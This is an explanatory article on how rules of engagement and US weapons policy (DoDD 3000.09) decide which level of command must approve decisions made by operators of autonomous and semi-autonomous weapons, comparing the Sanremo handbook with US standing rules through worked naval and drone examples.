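# Referring decisions up the chain of command: how rules of engagement limit operator authority in human-machine teams

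## Rules of engagement, command authority and human-machine teams

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority that set the circumstances and limits within which armed forces may use force or certain capabilities. They cover, for example, when a warship may fire warning shots, whom a patrol may detain and which weapons a unit may use without asking permission. They also specify which level of command may make a decision. An operator who lacks the authority to make a decision must refer it to a higher level of command.

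Armed forces now give many tasks to systems that work partly on their own, from programs that pick out objects in surveillance video to weapons that can choose and attack a target. The people who run these systems remain bound by rules of engagement (ROE). The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow the applicable ROE.

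### Law, orders and tactics

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a drafting guide for the forces of any country, includes the use of force, the positioning of forces and the employment of specific capabilities among the subjects of rules of engagement (ROE). The US definition is narrower. In *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* for 2020, ROE set out when US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement" with other forces. A program that only sorts possible targets does not engage anyone, so the Sanremo wording covers it more clearly than the US definition does. However, the Army chapter also includes granting or withholding authority to use a weapon system among the purposes of ROE.

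National authorities issue ROE, as do the governing bodies of international organisations such as the United Nations, with their members' agreement. In a multinational force, each country normally approves the rules for its own troops. Cole and colleagues note that some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as lawful commands.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is separate from ROE. It governs conduct in war and binds states and individuals whatever their own government would prefer. Among other things, it requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. ROE may narrow what the law allows but never exceed it, so a government can tell its forces to accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would tolerate, but not more.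 When an operator refers a decision upward, a superior can therefore release the operator from a restriction that the chain of command imposed, but no superior at any level can approve an unlawful attack.

Unlike ROE, orders assign missions and tasks. Tactics are the commander's methods for carrying them out. An order might send a drone crew to watch a road junction. The crew's tactics would set the drone's height and route, and the ROE would determine whether the crew may fire at what comes down the road. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter warns drafters to keep tactical control measures, weapon safety steps and long restatements of the law out of ROE, partly because writing tactics into the rules reduces flexibility. Even so, US commanders usually publish their ROE as part of an operations order, and the ROE have the force of an order for the lowest-ranking soldiers.

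### Three purposes in one text

Rules of engagement combine political, military and legal aims. The political aim may be to avoid provoking an opponent or to influence opinion abroad, for which a government can put certain targets or weapons off limits. The military aim is to fit the use of force to the mission. For example, a unit that goes overseas only to train may be allowed to fire only in self-defence. The legal aim is to keep commanders within domestic and international law.

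How much a junior commander may decide alone depends heavily on the kind of war and the government's aims, so the same crew with the same weapon could have different authority in two wars. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* contrasts a counter-insurgency campaign among civilians, where a government may want restraint, with a war of attrition against a near-equal enemy, where it may let relatively low-ranking commanders use certain weapons without asking first. The article was a reply to a 2025 speech in which Hegseth, the US defence secretary, attacked "stupid rules of engagement" and promised more authority for those doing the fighting. Its main objection was that a junior officer sees a list of permissions and prohibitions but not the national policy and legal reasoning behind it. This is also the basic case for referring decisions upward,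 because a more senior person may know of a reason for restraint that the operators could not guess, though it does not establish whether any given decision is assigned to the right level.

### From political leader to operator

The chain of command is the line of authority from a country's political leadership down to the individual in the field. In the United States, it starts with the president and the secretary of defence, who direct the combatant commanders, the four-star officers responsible for regions. The chain then runs through the commanders of task forces and smaller units to the operator, the person who activates, directs or supervises a system during a mission.

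Commanders usually tighten ROE as they pass them down this line. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter gives an example using unobserved indirect fire, such as artillery fire whose impacts nobody on the firing side can see. The combatant commander's rules place no restriction on it. The task force commander wants to limit its use and adds a restriction before sending the rules on, which then applies to every unit below. Commanders may add restrictions in this way, but they may not permit what a superior has withheld. Mark Martins, a retired US brigadier general and military lawyer quoted by Just Security, counted as many as nine subordinate levels at which the American standing rules undergo "amplification".

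At the lowest level, soldiers in many forces carry a pocket card that summarises the rules for their mission in short sentences, each with one idea. The model card for armed conflict that Cole and colleagues provide covers self-defence, shouting a warning, firing only aimed shots and which forces the soldier may attack, but not when to ask a superior for permission to fire. Soldiers cannot rely on reading a card in an emergency, and according to the Army chapter's guidance for trainers, they must have absorbed the principles beforehand. Much of the procedure for referring decisions upward is therefore in longer documents that the operator may never have read in full.

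Self-defence is partly exempt from this structure. Unit self-defence is a commander's right, and in some states also a duty, to defend the unit against an actual or imminent attack. US commanders keep this right whatever other limits their ROE contain, though some countries let higher authorities restrict it. Referral matters most when force is used to accomplish the mission and nobody is under attack.

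Operators may be able to use a weapon without having the authority to do so. Cole and colleagues print a sample table for four countries whose ships are stopping and searching vessels together. Ships from country D may fire to disable a vessel, ships from country A may do so only with permission from higher authority, and ships from B and C may not do it at all, though all of them might carry suitable guns. Similarly, a drone operator can have a weapon ready, a clear picture and a working radio link, but still need permission from higher authority to fire. Actual ROE create this situation in several ways. For example, retained measures are included in the ROE but need a named superior's approval before use, and US commanders use supplemental measures to grant or restrict particular actions.

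### People and machines on one task

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more partly autonomous systems that divide the tasks of a mission between them. Specialists disagree about how strictly to define the term. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency's technology forecasters, describe the field as in a "deep definitional crisis". They favour a strict definition under which people and machines depend on each other, adapt their roles as they go, communicate in both directions and share an understanding of the situation. Hardly any system in service met that standard when they wrote. The British defence ministry's broader definition, "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence … and robotics into warfighting systems", covers almost any use of an intelligent machine. The broad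 definition is sufficient for questions of authority, because ROE bind the operator whether or not the machine meets the strict one.

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, is an example of decision support. According to Rickli and colleagues, its algorithms detect, categorise and flag objects of interest in surveillance footage, and people decide what to do about them. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes such systems by the extent of their role: some organise data, some predict, and some recommend a course of action. None of these functions releases a weapon, but a recommendation can strongly influence the person who does, particularly under stress.

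A supervised armed drone gives the machine a more direct role in an attack. In an example that Rickli and colleagues call familiar from modern conflicts, an operator flies a drone whose image-recognition software identifies targets. The operator then either sends the target's location to an artillery unit or drops the drone's own payload.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes in full, explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can attack without further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the Pentagon had deleted the word "human" before "operator" in its revised definition, but had also defined an operator as a person.

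Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, fit this description or come close to it. They usually attack with human approval, but Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that attack without that approval in the final stage of flight. If a person picked the target before that stage, the weapon engaged the target but arguably did not select it, so people disagree about whether to call it autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a situation in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

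Writers on these systems often describe the person as in, on or off "the loop". A person in the loop must authorise each attack. A person on the loop supervises and may have only a short time to veto an attack. Off the loop, no human is involved in the attack. These terms are useful, but they describe the person's relation to the machine and leave out the relation to a commander. An operator in the loop may be physically able to launch an attack without having the authority to do so.

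### Handover and referral

A handover, in which a machine passes a decision to its operator, is easily confused with a referral, in which the operator passes a decision to a superior.

According to the extract in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the US directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The extract does not address whether the operator has the authority to give that input. The requirement to refer decisions upward comes from the rules about command. Cole and colleagues require commanders who find their ROE unclear or insufficient to seek clarification from higher authority immediately.

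Suppose a drone is patrolling a marked area in which its operator may strike armoured vehicles, and a vehicle it is tracking drives across the boundary. The software breaks off and hands over to the operator with a prompt. The operator can see that it is an enemy vehicle within the weapon's range. But a commander two levels up drew the boundary, and only that commander or someone more senior can move it. If the operator wants to strike, they have to send a request up the chain of command.

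A handover from the software to the operator and a referral up the chain of command can each happen without the other. If the software cannot classify a blurred image and the operator recognises a friendly vehicle, the operator calls off the attack without referring the decision. A referral is needed even when the software works correctly if the operator notices a crowd near the target and realises that the likely harm is more than an officer of that rank may accept. Handovers come from the limits of a design, so better engineering may make them rarer, but referrals come from limits on a person's authority, which better software does not extend.

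According to Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, a decision must go up the chain of command when nobody anticipated the situation, or when nobody had previously authorised the system or that use of it.

The Pentagon's earlier directive, from 2012, listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors, jamming and decoys, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. Such a situation may lead to a handover or to a malfunction that no one notices in time, but it calls for referral only if the right response lies outside the operator's authority. In the Army chapter's example, a whole unit may have to request additional rules because it receives a mission that the people who wrote its ROE could not have foreseen.

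An unauthorised use can arise even when nothing unexpected has happened. For example, an officer might propose using a program to rank people for attack when headquarters has approved it only for finding vehicles in video. The program may even do the job well, but the permission does not cover it. In practice the triggers will often occur together, because an unexpected event tempts people to put a tool to a new use.

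The effect of referral on the team is harder to predict by reasoning alone. Referral brings in someone with wider knowledge and more authority, but that person usually has a poorer view of the scene, and the answer takes time. An operator with a few seconds to veto an attack cannot consult headquarters, so the operator must either stop the weapon or have settled the question before launch. ROE compel referral in some cases, but they are also meant to make it unnecessary in others. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter explains that they carry national policy into the field, particularly where commanders may be unable to communicate with higher authority.

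### The secrecy of real rules

Most ROE for actual operations are secret. They generally carry the same classification as the operation plan, and almost all reviewers of the Sanremo handbook thought this was necessary. The current US standing rules, issued in 2005, are classified SECRET as a whole. Large parts of the main body and the enclosure on self-defence are public, but the enclosures on maritime, air, land, space and information operations are not. Secrecy also hampers military professionals. Dennis Mandsager of the US Naval War College, who started the Sanremo project, wrote that officers came to international courses knowing either little about ROE or only classified rules that they could not discuss with one another.

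Most of the publicly available material on rules of engagement is for drafting and training. It includes the Sanremo handbook, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* (a similar guide for national and multinational use), the unclassified American extracts and sample soldiers' cards. These texts show how a rule can require someone to seek approval, but not how often operators do so or how long they wait for an answer. Many of the Sanremo rules have the word "SPECIFY" where a real document would name the weapon, the distance or the commander who must approve.

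## What published rules of engagement require

Rules of engagement can take a decision away from an operator by forbidding an action, reserving it for a named superior or not mentioning it. Of the two main public texts, the Sanremo handbook gives a commander no authority to take an action the rules don't mention, while the US standing rules usually allow it. An unusual request from an operator might therefore have to go to a distant headquarters in one force, while the operator's immediate superior could decide it in another.

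### Silence as a prohibition

Cole and colleagues call the Sanremo handbook's approach "restrictive". If the rules for an operation do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to use it, except in individual and unit self-defence. Drafters build the permissions they need from a menu of numbered rules, grouped into series by activity. Series 23, for example, covers warning shots outside self-defence. A drafter can prohibit them, allow them only to enforce particular instructions, or allow them without conditions.

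Every set of rules must include a rule from each of the series on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of other people, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if that rule is a prohibition. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule from series 20, on the use of force to accomplish the mission, because without one the force may not conduct attacks. In an armed conflict, the drafters must add rules on military objectives and on neutrals.

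The default has exceptions. Ships and aircraft need no rule to exercise the ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight. A unit may also use direct fire and observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts it, but it needs a rule permitting unobserved indirect fire. So even in a restrictive text, what a unit may do when no rule applies can depend on the type of fire.

The menu dates from 2009 and has no series for uncrewed or autonomous systems. Cole and colleagues knew they could not foresee every mission, so they left spare numbers for drafters to add their own rules. Neither this handbook nor the 2022 *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* binds any force until a competent authority issues rules based on it.

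Without such a series, it is unclear whether a ship's captain who has permission to attack enemy craft may let an uncrewed boat choose among them by itself. Cole and colleagues treat the tactical use of an approved rule as a matter of command judgement, so the captain could regard the boat's autonomous mode as a way of carrying out the permitted attack. But they also say that ROE authorise or limit the employment of specific capabilities. On that reading, the captain has no authority to use the autonomous mode until someone writes a rule for it. A captain who is unsure has to seek clarification, so doubt about whether an old permission covers a new kind of machine may create a duty to refer the decision, even if no rule mentions the machine.

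### Retained rules and requests

A retained rule has a line naming the commander who must approve its use. That commander normally gives approval by the quickest appropriate means and confirms it formally. In some series, Cole and colleagues write this condition into the rule itself. For example, their rules on attacking computer networks begin with "when authorised by" and a blank for the approval authority.

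The approval may cover a single case, a set period, or a whole area or mission. The choice matters a great deal to an operator supervising fast machines, who has to call before every engagement if the commander insists on approving each case. An approval that covers six hours in one stretch of water lets the operator act at once until the time runs out or the machines leave the area. The commander still makes the decision, but earlier and knowing less about the particular target.

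Cole and colleagues illustrate retained rules with an invented naval operation called Restore Stability, which enforces United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. The captain of a ship in the operation may fire warning shots on their own authority to make a vessel comply. To disable a vessel with gunfire, the captain needs approval from the commander of the operation. To board a suspect vessel that does not comply, the captain needs approval from the commander of the multinational force, one level higher. Boarding probably requires more senior approval than gunfire because a boarding party asserts jurisdiction over another country's ship, which is a matter of law and diplomacy as well as force.

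If the rules contain no suitable permission, even in retained form, any commander in the operational chain can send a request message to a superior. The commander must explain why the force needs the rule and what will follow if the superior does not approve it. An operator who commands nobody has to persuade a commander to make the request. The superior approves or refuses it in an authorisation message. An implementation message then puts an approved rule into effect among the units below. The commander who sends this message may add restrictions or hold back some of what headquarters has allowed, so the operator who prompted a successful request may still not receive the permission.

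In the Restore Stability example, warships from a neighbouring country, Bravo, harass the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander of the operation asks for two new rules. The first would permit force, including deadly force, against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission. The second would let ships enter Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt the smuggling. The commander of the multinational force approves the first but refuses the second, because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. A ship's crew might think the smuggling justified entering Bravo's waters, since nothing they could see from the ship would reveal the diplomatic plans.

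The sample reply also contains a mistake. Its opening paragraph grants rule 20C, which the force already had, while the list below grants 20D, the rule the commander had requested. Cole and colleagues missed this despite testing and revising their drafts for three years, so a headquarters writing under pressure could easily make a similar mistake, and the recipient would have to ask again. Their message format offers some protection because every message repeats the complete list of rules in force, so commanders need to keep only the latest message.

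### The American default

In 2020, the US Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter still listed the 2005 edition of the US standing rules as current. The Department of Defense (2023) released a heavily redacted copy of that edition in response to a freedom-of-information request. The rules are meant to be "permissive in nature", so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish a mission unless a supplemental measure restricts it or it requires approval from the secretary of defence or a combatant commander.

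The same document reverses this default for most work inside the United States. When troops support civil authorities or defend US territory on land, they need the secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the domestic rules do not already allow. The same applies to those who guard US bases, including bases abroad. The permissive default therefore applies to military operations overseas and to air and maritime defence at home, where the drafters expected commanders to need more freedom.

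Supplemental measures adapt the standing rules to a particular mission. The numbering shows who controls each one.

| Measure numbers | Who may use them | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The secretary of defence | Permit an action that commanders otherwise may not take |
| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the secretary withholds the power | Permit an action that lower commanders otherwise may not take |
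| 200 and above | Subordinate commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Restrict an action that commanders otherwise may take |

The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter draws the division between permitting and restricting, which means that the US system contains a restrictive system within it. For actions in the top two tiers, a commander without a supplemental measure must ask permission, much like a commander under the Sanremo handbook. For actions in lower tiers, a commander needs no permission and can lose authority only if someone withdraws it.

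The Department of Defense deleted most of the measures from the public copy, but other passages show some of the decisions reserved for the secretary. Within the department, only the secretary may approve maritime interception operations, in which naval forces stop and check other countries' vessels. Troops also need the secretary's authorisation to accompany police on counter-drug operations in the field, and to use email or web pages for psychological operations. The secretary seems to keep these decisions because of their political and legal consequences. None of the actions is especially destructive, so the amount of force involved is a poor guide to how high a decision must go.

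Commanders at all levels may tighten rules that the secretary has approved, but they must notify the secretary, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as soon as practicable. The Sanremo handbook's passage on restricting rules contains no such duty. Notification gives the Pentagon a chance to notice when a cautious headquarters has withdrawn authority that the secretary intended junior commanders to have. It may also discourage some commanders from adding restrictions, although the public text does not show how often they add them.

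A request for more authority goes up from one headquarters to the next. In a sample message in the US standing rules, a task force asks a combatant commander for measure 110, which would let it use riot-control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and facilities. The commander on the scene wants the measure because the area has a high crime rate. The message goes to one addressee who can approve it, with copies to about twenty others, including the secretary of defence and the Defense Logistics Agency. If a combatant commander needs a measure that only the secretary can approve, the request goes to the secretary through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

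The guidance tells planners to consider how each possible plan would fare if superiors refused a request. It also tells them to identify rules that a higher headquarters normally keeps under its own control but that subordinates will need at decisive points, so that the headquarters can delegate those rules in advance. For a human-machine team, this preparation could matter more than the speed of the request procedure. A commander can decide before launch whether an operator may fire near a border, but probably not while a drone is approaching it.

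The US text also differs from Vestner, who argued that a decision must go up the chain when nobody had anticipated the situation. One aim of supplemental measures is to explain enough of the underlying policy for commanders to deal with "unforeseen situations when immediate decisions and reactions are required". Under one sample message, for example, US forces should stay neutral in a border conflict and discourage a third country from restarting it, by all means short of armed force. A captain who meets an unexpected vessel can work out a response from that aim. Under the US rules, then, a surprise alone does not oblige a commander to refer a decision, but the commander must do so if the response would require an action that a superior has reserved or restricted.

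### NATO and other multinational forces

NATO has its own ROE document, MC 362/1, but member states can place tighter limits, usually called national caveats, on their own troops. An operator may therefore have permission from a NATO commander and still need it from a national superior. Cole and colleagues advise countries to negotiate over such differences rather than simply adopt the most restrictive position among them. If differences remain, countries should tell one another about them so that the commander can give a task to a unit whose national rules allow it.

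American troops under the control of a multinational force follow its ROE for accomplishing the mission only if the secretary of defence has ordered it. If those rules seem to conflict with the US right of self-defence, the troops refer the question up the American chain of command. They continue to operate under US rules until they receive an answer, according to the copy of those rules that the Department of Defense released. An American operator in a NATO mission may therefore have to send one question to a NATO headquarters and another to a US one.

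The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a collection of documents and commentary, describes a similar arrangement in a leaked 27-page annex from 2005, which set the rules for every force under the Multi-National Division in Baghdad. Coalition members could impose stricter rules in line with their national caveats, and commanders were to deal with conflicts between rules case by case. The annex shows that national caveats applied even within a division in one city, but it does not show how long anyone waited when rules conflicted.

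### Limits on civilian harm

An estimate of civilian casualties can determine who may approve an attack. The law of armed conflict limits the civilian harm an attack may cause, but Cole and colleagues write that a commander or higher authority may set a stricter standard in exceptional cases. That standard might rule out any attack with foreseeable civilian harm, or any attack likely to kill or injure more than a specified number of people or members of a specified group, such as children. It might also protect particular civilian objects, or require the force to disable certain targets instead of destroying them.

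Although each of these limits is written as a prohibition, together they can create levels of approval, because a commander may tighten a superior's limit but not loosen it. In an invented example, a force commander forbids subordinates to make attacks likely to kill more than three civilians, and a ship's captain under that commander forbids the ship's drone operators to make attacks likely to kill any. If the estimate for a target is zero, the operator may decide. If it is two, the operator must ask the captain, who can relax the ship's own limit. If it is five, the captain cannot approve the attack and must ask the force commander. The Sanremo handbook leaves the number blank, and the public text of the US supplemental measures contains no casualty threshold. Actual figures belong in the orders for particular operations, which are usually secret.

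Whoever makes the estimate also determines, in effect, whether a more senior person hears about the case. If an operator or a program records a courtyard as empty when four people are sheltering under its roof, the estimate stays at zero and the operator appears to have full authority. Nobody has broken the threshold rule, but the case is not referred as it should be, because nobody recognised that it was doubtful.

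Cole and colleagues also provide an eleven-step checklist for planning an attack. It begins with whether the attacker has authority under the ROE or orders, and whether the target is on a list of prohibited or restricted targets. Later questions cover the target's military value, the expected civilian harm, whether the directive and the ROE permit that harm, and whether another target would offer the same advantage at less risk. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, warn civilians. Several answers lead to the instruction "do not attack", but none tells the attacker to ask a superior.

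Referral can still change some of those answers. A superior may be able to supply missing authority, release a target that only policy protects or relax a limit on civilian harm. But if an operator stops because the attack would be unlawful, a request might at most bring better information about the target. The attacker must also reassess if circumstances change after approval, so an operator cannot rely on a superior's earlier consent when civilians walk into view.

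### Self-defence when nobody is aboard

A commander who may defend the unit does not have to ask permission first, so the scope of self-defence determines how many urgent decisions never go up the chain. Both texts allow force in response to a hostile act, such as an attack, or to hostile intent, which includes the threat of an imminent attack. Cole and colleagues list actions that may show hostile intent, including aiming weapons, closing to within firing range and passing on targeting information, but warn that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent exists. They permit force only if peaceful ways of preventing the attack have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

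The US version is broader. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent. Hostile acts include attacks on US forces and force that directly prevents them from carrying out their mission. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter adds that troops should, but do not have to, try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit. It also says that the line between self-defence and accomplishing a mission is not always clear and may look different at different levels of command. An operator and a headquarters could therefore disagree about whether the operator had to refer the decision.

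Neither text clearly addresses an attack on an uncrewed machine. Cole and colleagues treat force to protect property as self-defence if losing the property would put people in danger. An uncrewed boat whose sensors give a nearby ship its only warning of attack might qualify. If no life is at risk, using force to protect property requires a separate rule. Drafters can choose a rule that forbids force for this purpose, allows only non-deadly force, or allows deadly force. If they choose none, the restrictive default applies. The operator of an uncrewed boat would then have to let an attacker sink it or obtain more authority, unless the ROE already permitted attacks on that enemy.

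The handbook can also be read as letting a commander defend the uncrewed boats, because a commander may defend the unit and a naval unit ordinarily includes its equipment. Drafters can avoid this argument by using the blank in the rule on unit self-defence to name the boats as units that the force may defend, or by naming them in a rule on protecting specified property. Either solution works only if the drafters think of it before the operation starts.

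The US wording is easier to apply to an uncrewed machine. An attack on an uncrewed naval boat is arguably a use of force against US forces, and it may also stop them from carrying out their mission. In the copy that the Department of Defense released, the closest parallel is the treatment of satellites, nearly all of which are uncrewed. The rules provide for force in self-defence of satellites and other space assets, but tell commanders to prefer local, reversible and temporary effects. A commander who controls a satellite may always take passive steps to protect it, such as moving it or turning it off. Under another passage, a foreign force commits a hostile act if it uses force to stop the United States from recovering certain government property at sea. These provisions show that the drafters did not always require a threat to life, but they do not establish a general right to kill people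 to defend a machine.

The legal status of an uncrewed vessel may also matter. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) describes guidance for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard. Under it, the navy may designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a crew under military discipline operates it, even remotely. A vessel without that status may take part in hostilities only if it is launched from a warship and acts as an extension of it. The guidance concerns the right to fight and to navigate. It strengthens the argument that an uncrewed boat is a unit, or part of one, but does not settle whether its commander may use deadly force to save it.

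Even if the exception applies, the decision may not belong to the operator. The right and duty of unit self-defence rest with the unit commander, who under the US rules may limit individual self-defence by members of the unit. An operator safe on another ship is not personally under attack, so any force the operator uses to save a boat would be on behalf of the unit and within limits the commander had set.

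### Armed uncrewed boats under both approaches

Suppose an operator on a warship supervises several armed uncrewed boats during an armed conflict and has clearance to engage hostile craft in a marked area. In a Sanremo-style text, the clearance would come from rule 30A, with the area filled in and the enemy's surface craft listed as targets. A rule from series 31 would specify how the operator must identify them. In the US system, an appropriate authority would already have declared the enemy force hostile. US forces could then attack its members because of their status, without waiting for a hostile act.

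**In Case A, a hostile craft shelters beside a fishing boat.** The craft remains a permitted target under both systems, so the operator needs no new rule to attack it. But the fishing boat may block the view, and if the ROE require visual identification, the operator must regain sight of the craft before firing. The operator and the ship's captain must also consider whether they could wait for the craft to move away, use a smaller weapon or warn the fishermen.

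If civilian harm is still expected, the decision belongs to whoever has authority over the applicable limit. The captain may reconsider a ban on attacks that would endanger civilians if only the captain imposed it, but must pass the request up the chain of command if the force commander did. In either case, the commander's restriction overrides the US default.

The two approaches may give different answers if nobody has set a limit. Under the US rules, the captain could decide within the law of armed conflict without asking anyone. The captain's authority under the Sanremo handbook is less certain. Cole and colleagues present limits stricter than the law as exceptional, which suggests that the ordinary legal standard applies when the ROE do not mention civilian harm. But their checklist allows an attack only if the targeting directive and ROE permit such harm, so a careful captain could read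 silence as a refusal and ask for clarification. Either way, the legal limit on excessive civilian harm still protects the people on the fishing boat.

**In Case B, the operator wants to fire at an aerial drone.** The boats' guns may be able to hit it, but the clearance covers hostile craft on the water. The US directive on autonomous weapons, partly reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires the controls to indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. But the authority to use the gun against a new kind of target has to come from the ROE and the operator's orders.

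Under the Sanremo approach, the list of surface targets does not cover the drone. The menu has series for air-to-air fire and for aircraft weapons used against targets on or below the surface, but none for fire from the surface at aircraft. A broad version of rule 30A, permitting attacks on all military objectives in the area, could cover the drone, but the narrower version in this example does not, and the captain cannot broaden it. Unless self-defence applies, the captain must send a request explaining why the boats need to engage drones and what will happen if permission is refused. The request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with authority to grant a new rule.

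Under the US approach, the operator also has to ask, because the clearance to engage surface craft limits the operator's authority. But if the drone belongs to the declared hostile force and no superior has restricted fire at aircraft, the captain may approve the attack immediately. The captain doesn't need a rule that expressly mentions surface-to-air fire, since the boat's gun is a lawful weapon available for the mission. The default thus changes how far up the chain of command the request must go, though the operator has to make it in either case.

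US air-defence rules might still require the captain to consult someone else. The Department of Defense removed the details of when area air-defence commanders may order an engagement, and a supplemental measure could restrict the captain. Before firing in self-defence at an object in the air, US forces must consider whether they have identified it correctly, whether it might be a civilian aircraft or an aircraft in distress, and whether it is uncrewed. The public text does not specify how much it should matter that an aircraft is uncrewed. Shooting down a drone would put no pilot at risk, but falling debris or a mistaken identification could still kill someone.

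The answer changes again if the drone begins to attack. If it dives towards the crewed warship, the captain may use the uncrewed boats to defend the ship under either system, without requesting a new rule. If it dives towards one of the uncrewed boats, a captain under US rules has a good argument for firing. A captain under Sanremo-style rules would want the boats to be named in the ROE, either as units to defend or as property that the force may protect. A drone that only circles overhead is harder to judge. Sending the ship's position to an enemy missile battery could show hostile intent, but the operator may be unable to tell whether the drone is transmitting targets or only filming.

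## What weapons policies say about unapproved uses

Before a force receives a new weapon, officials examine its intended targets, where it will operate and which countermeasures it will face, and they approve it on that basis. An operator who uses the weapon for another purpose may lack authority to do so, even if the target is lawful and the rules of engagement allow an attack on it.

In the United States, the main policy of this kind is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an officer who misuses a stand-alone video-search program to rank people for attack, and any prohibition has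 to come from the rules of engagement, orders or a separate AI policy.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to authorise each attack. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

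### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. Under the 2023 edition's narrow definition, a particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, considered this the most significant clarification in the new text. An operator who sends a missile against a column on a certain road has selected the target, but if the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model in the valley, the weapon selects the target and the directive classifies it as autonomous.

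Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. At both stages, the officials check whether the weapon can stay within limits of time and area, whether its targeting logic accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they must also verify that trained operators can follow the ROE that apply or that the department can reasonably expect to apply. They may therefore have to predict the ROE for wars that have not begun, and a commander may later receive ROE that the officials did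 not consider.

Four kinds of weapon go through the ordinary purchasing process without this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again selecting only equipment
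- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jammers

Scharre gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples of equipment. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023, and before then the department needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on one. On an armed uncrewed boat, a supervised automatic mode for shooting down incoming drones therefore needs no senior review, but a mode for seeking out enemy craft does.

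The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Scharre calls an "escape clause". He also notes that the old text joined the three officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the new text uses "or", so in theory any one of them can now request it without the others' agreement. The ROE and the law of armed conflict still apply when the review is waived.

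Before 2023, many people in the department did not understand what the review was for. Some leaders thought it was a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous weapons, according to an article in Lawfare. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, with a flow chart and a working group to advise them. Human Rights Watch judged the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

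### New uses of an approved weapon

Senior officials approve a weapon for particular uses. The department must review the weapon again, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre called this requirement "particularly consequential" because the 2012 edition had not specified which modifications needed new approval.

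The directive does not define "substantially". If a munition is approved to hunt air-defence radars in open desert, engineers who teach it to recognise rocket launchers change its targets, and a commander who sends it into a city changes its environment, even if nobody touches the software. Both changes probably call for a new review. Routine improvements to the recognition software are harder to classify. They need further testing after the weapon enters service, but they may not need review by the three officials. The directive also requires engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon's AI rapidly, so they might finish a correction long before anyone decides whether it needs senior approval.

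Combatant commanders must use these weapons in line with their design, testing, operator training and approval. They must also prevent anyone from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, unless the senior reviewers have specifically approved this. For example, a warship may carry a supervised automatic gun that is exempt because it protects the ship from missiles and aircraft. The exemption would no longer apply if the crew set the gun to select and shoot at people on a pier, even though the gun and perhaps its software would be the same.

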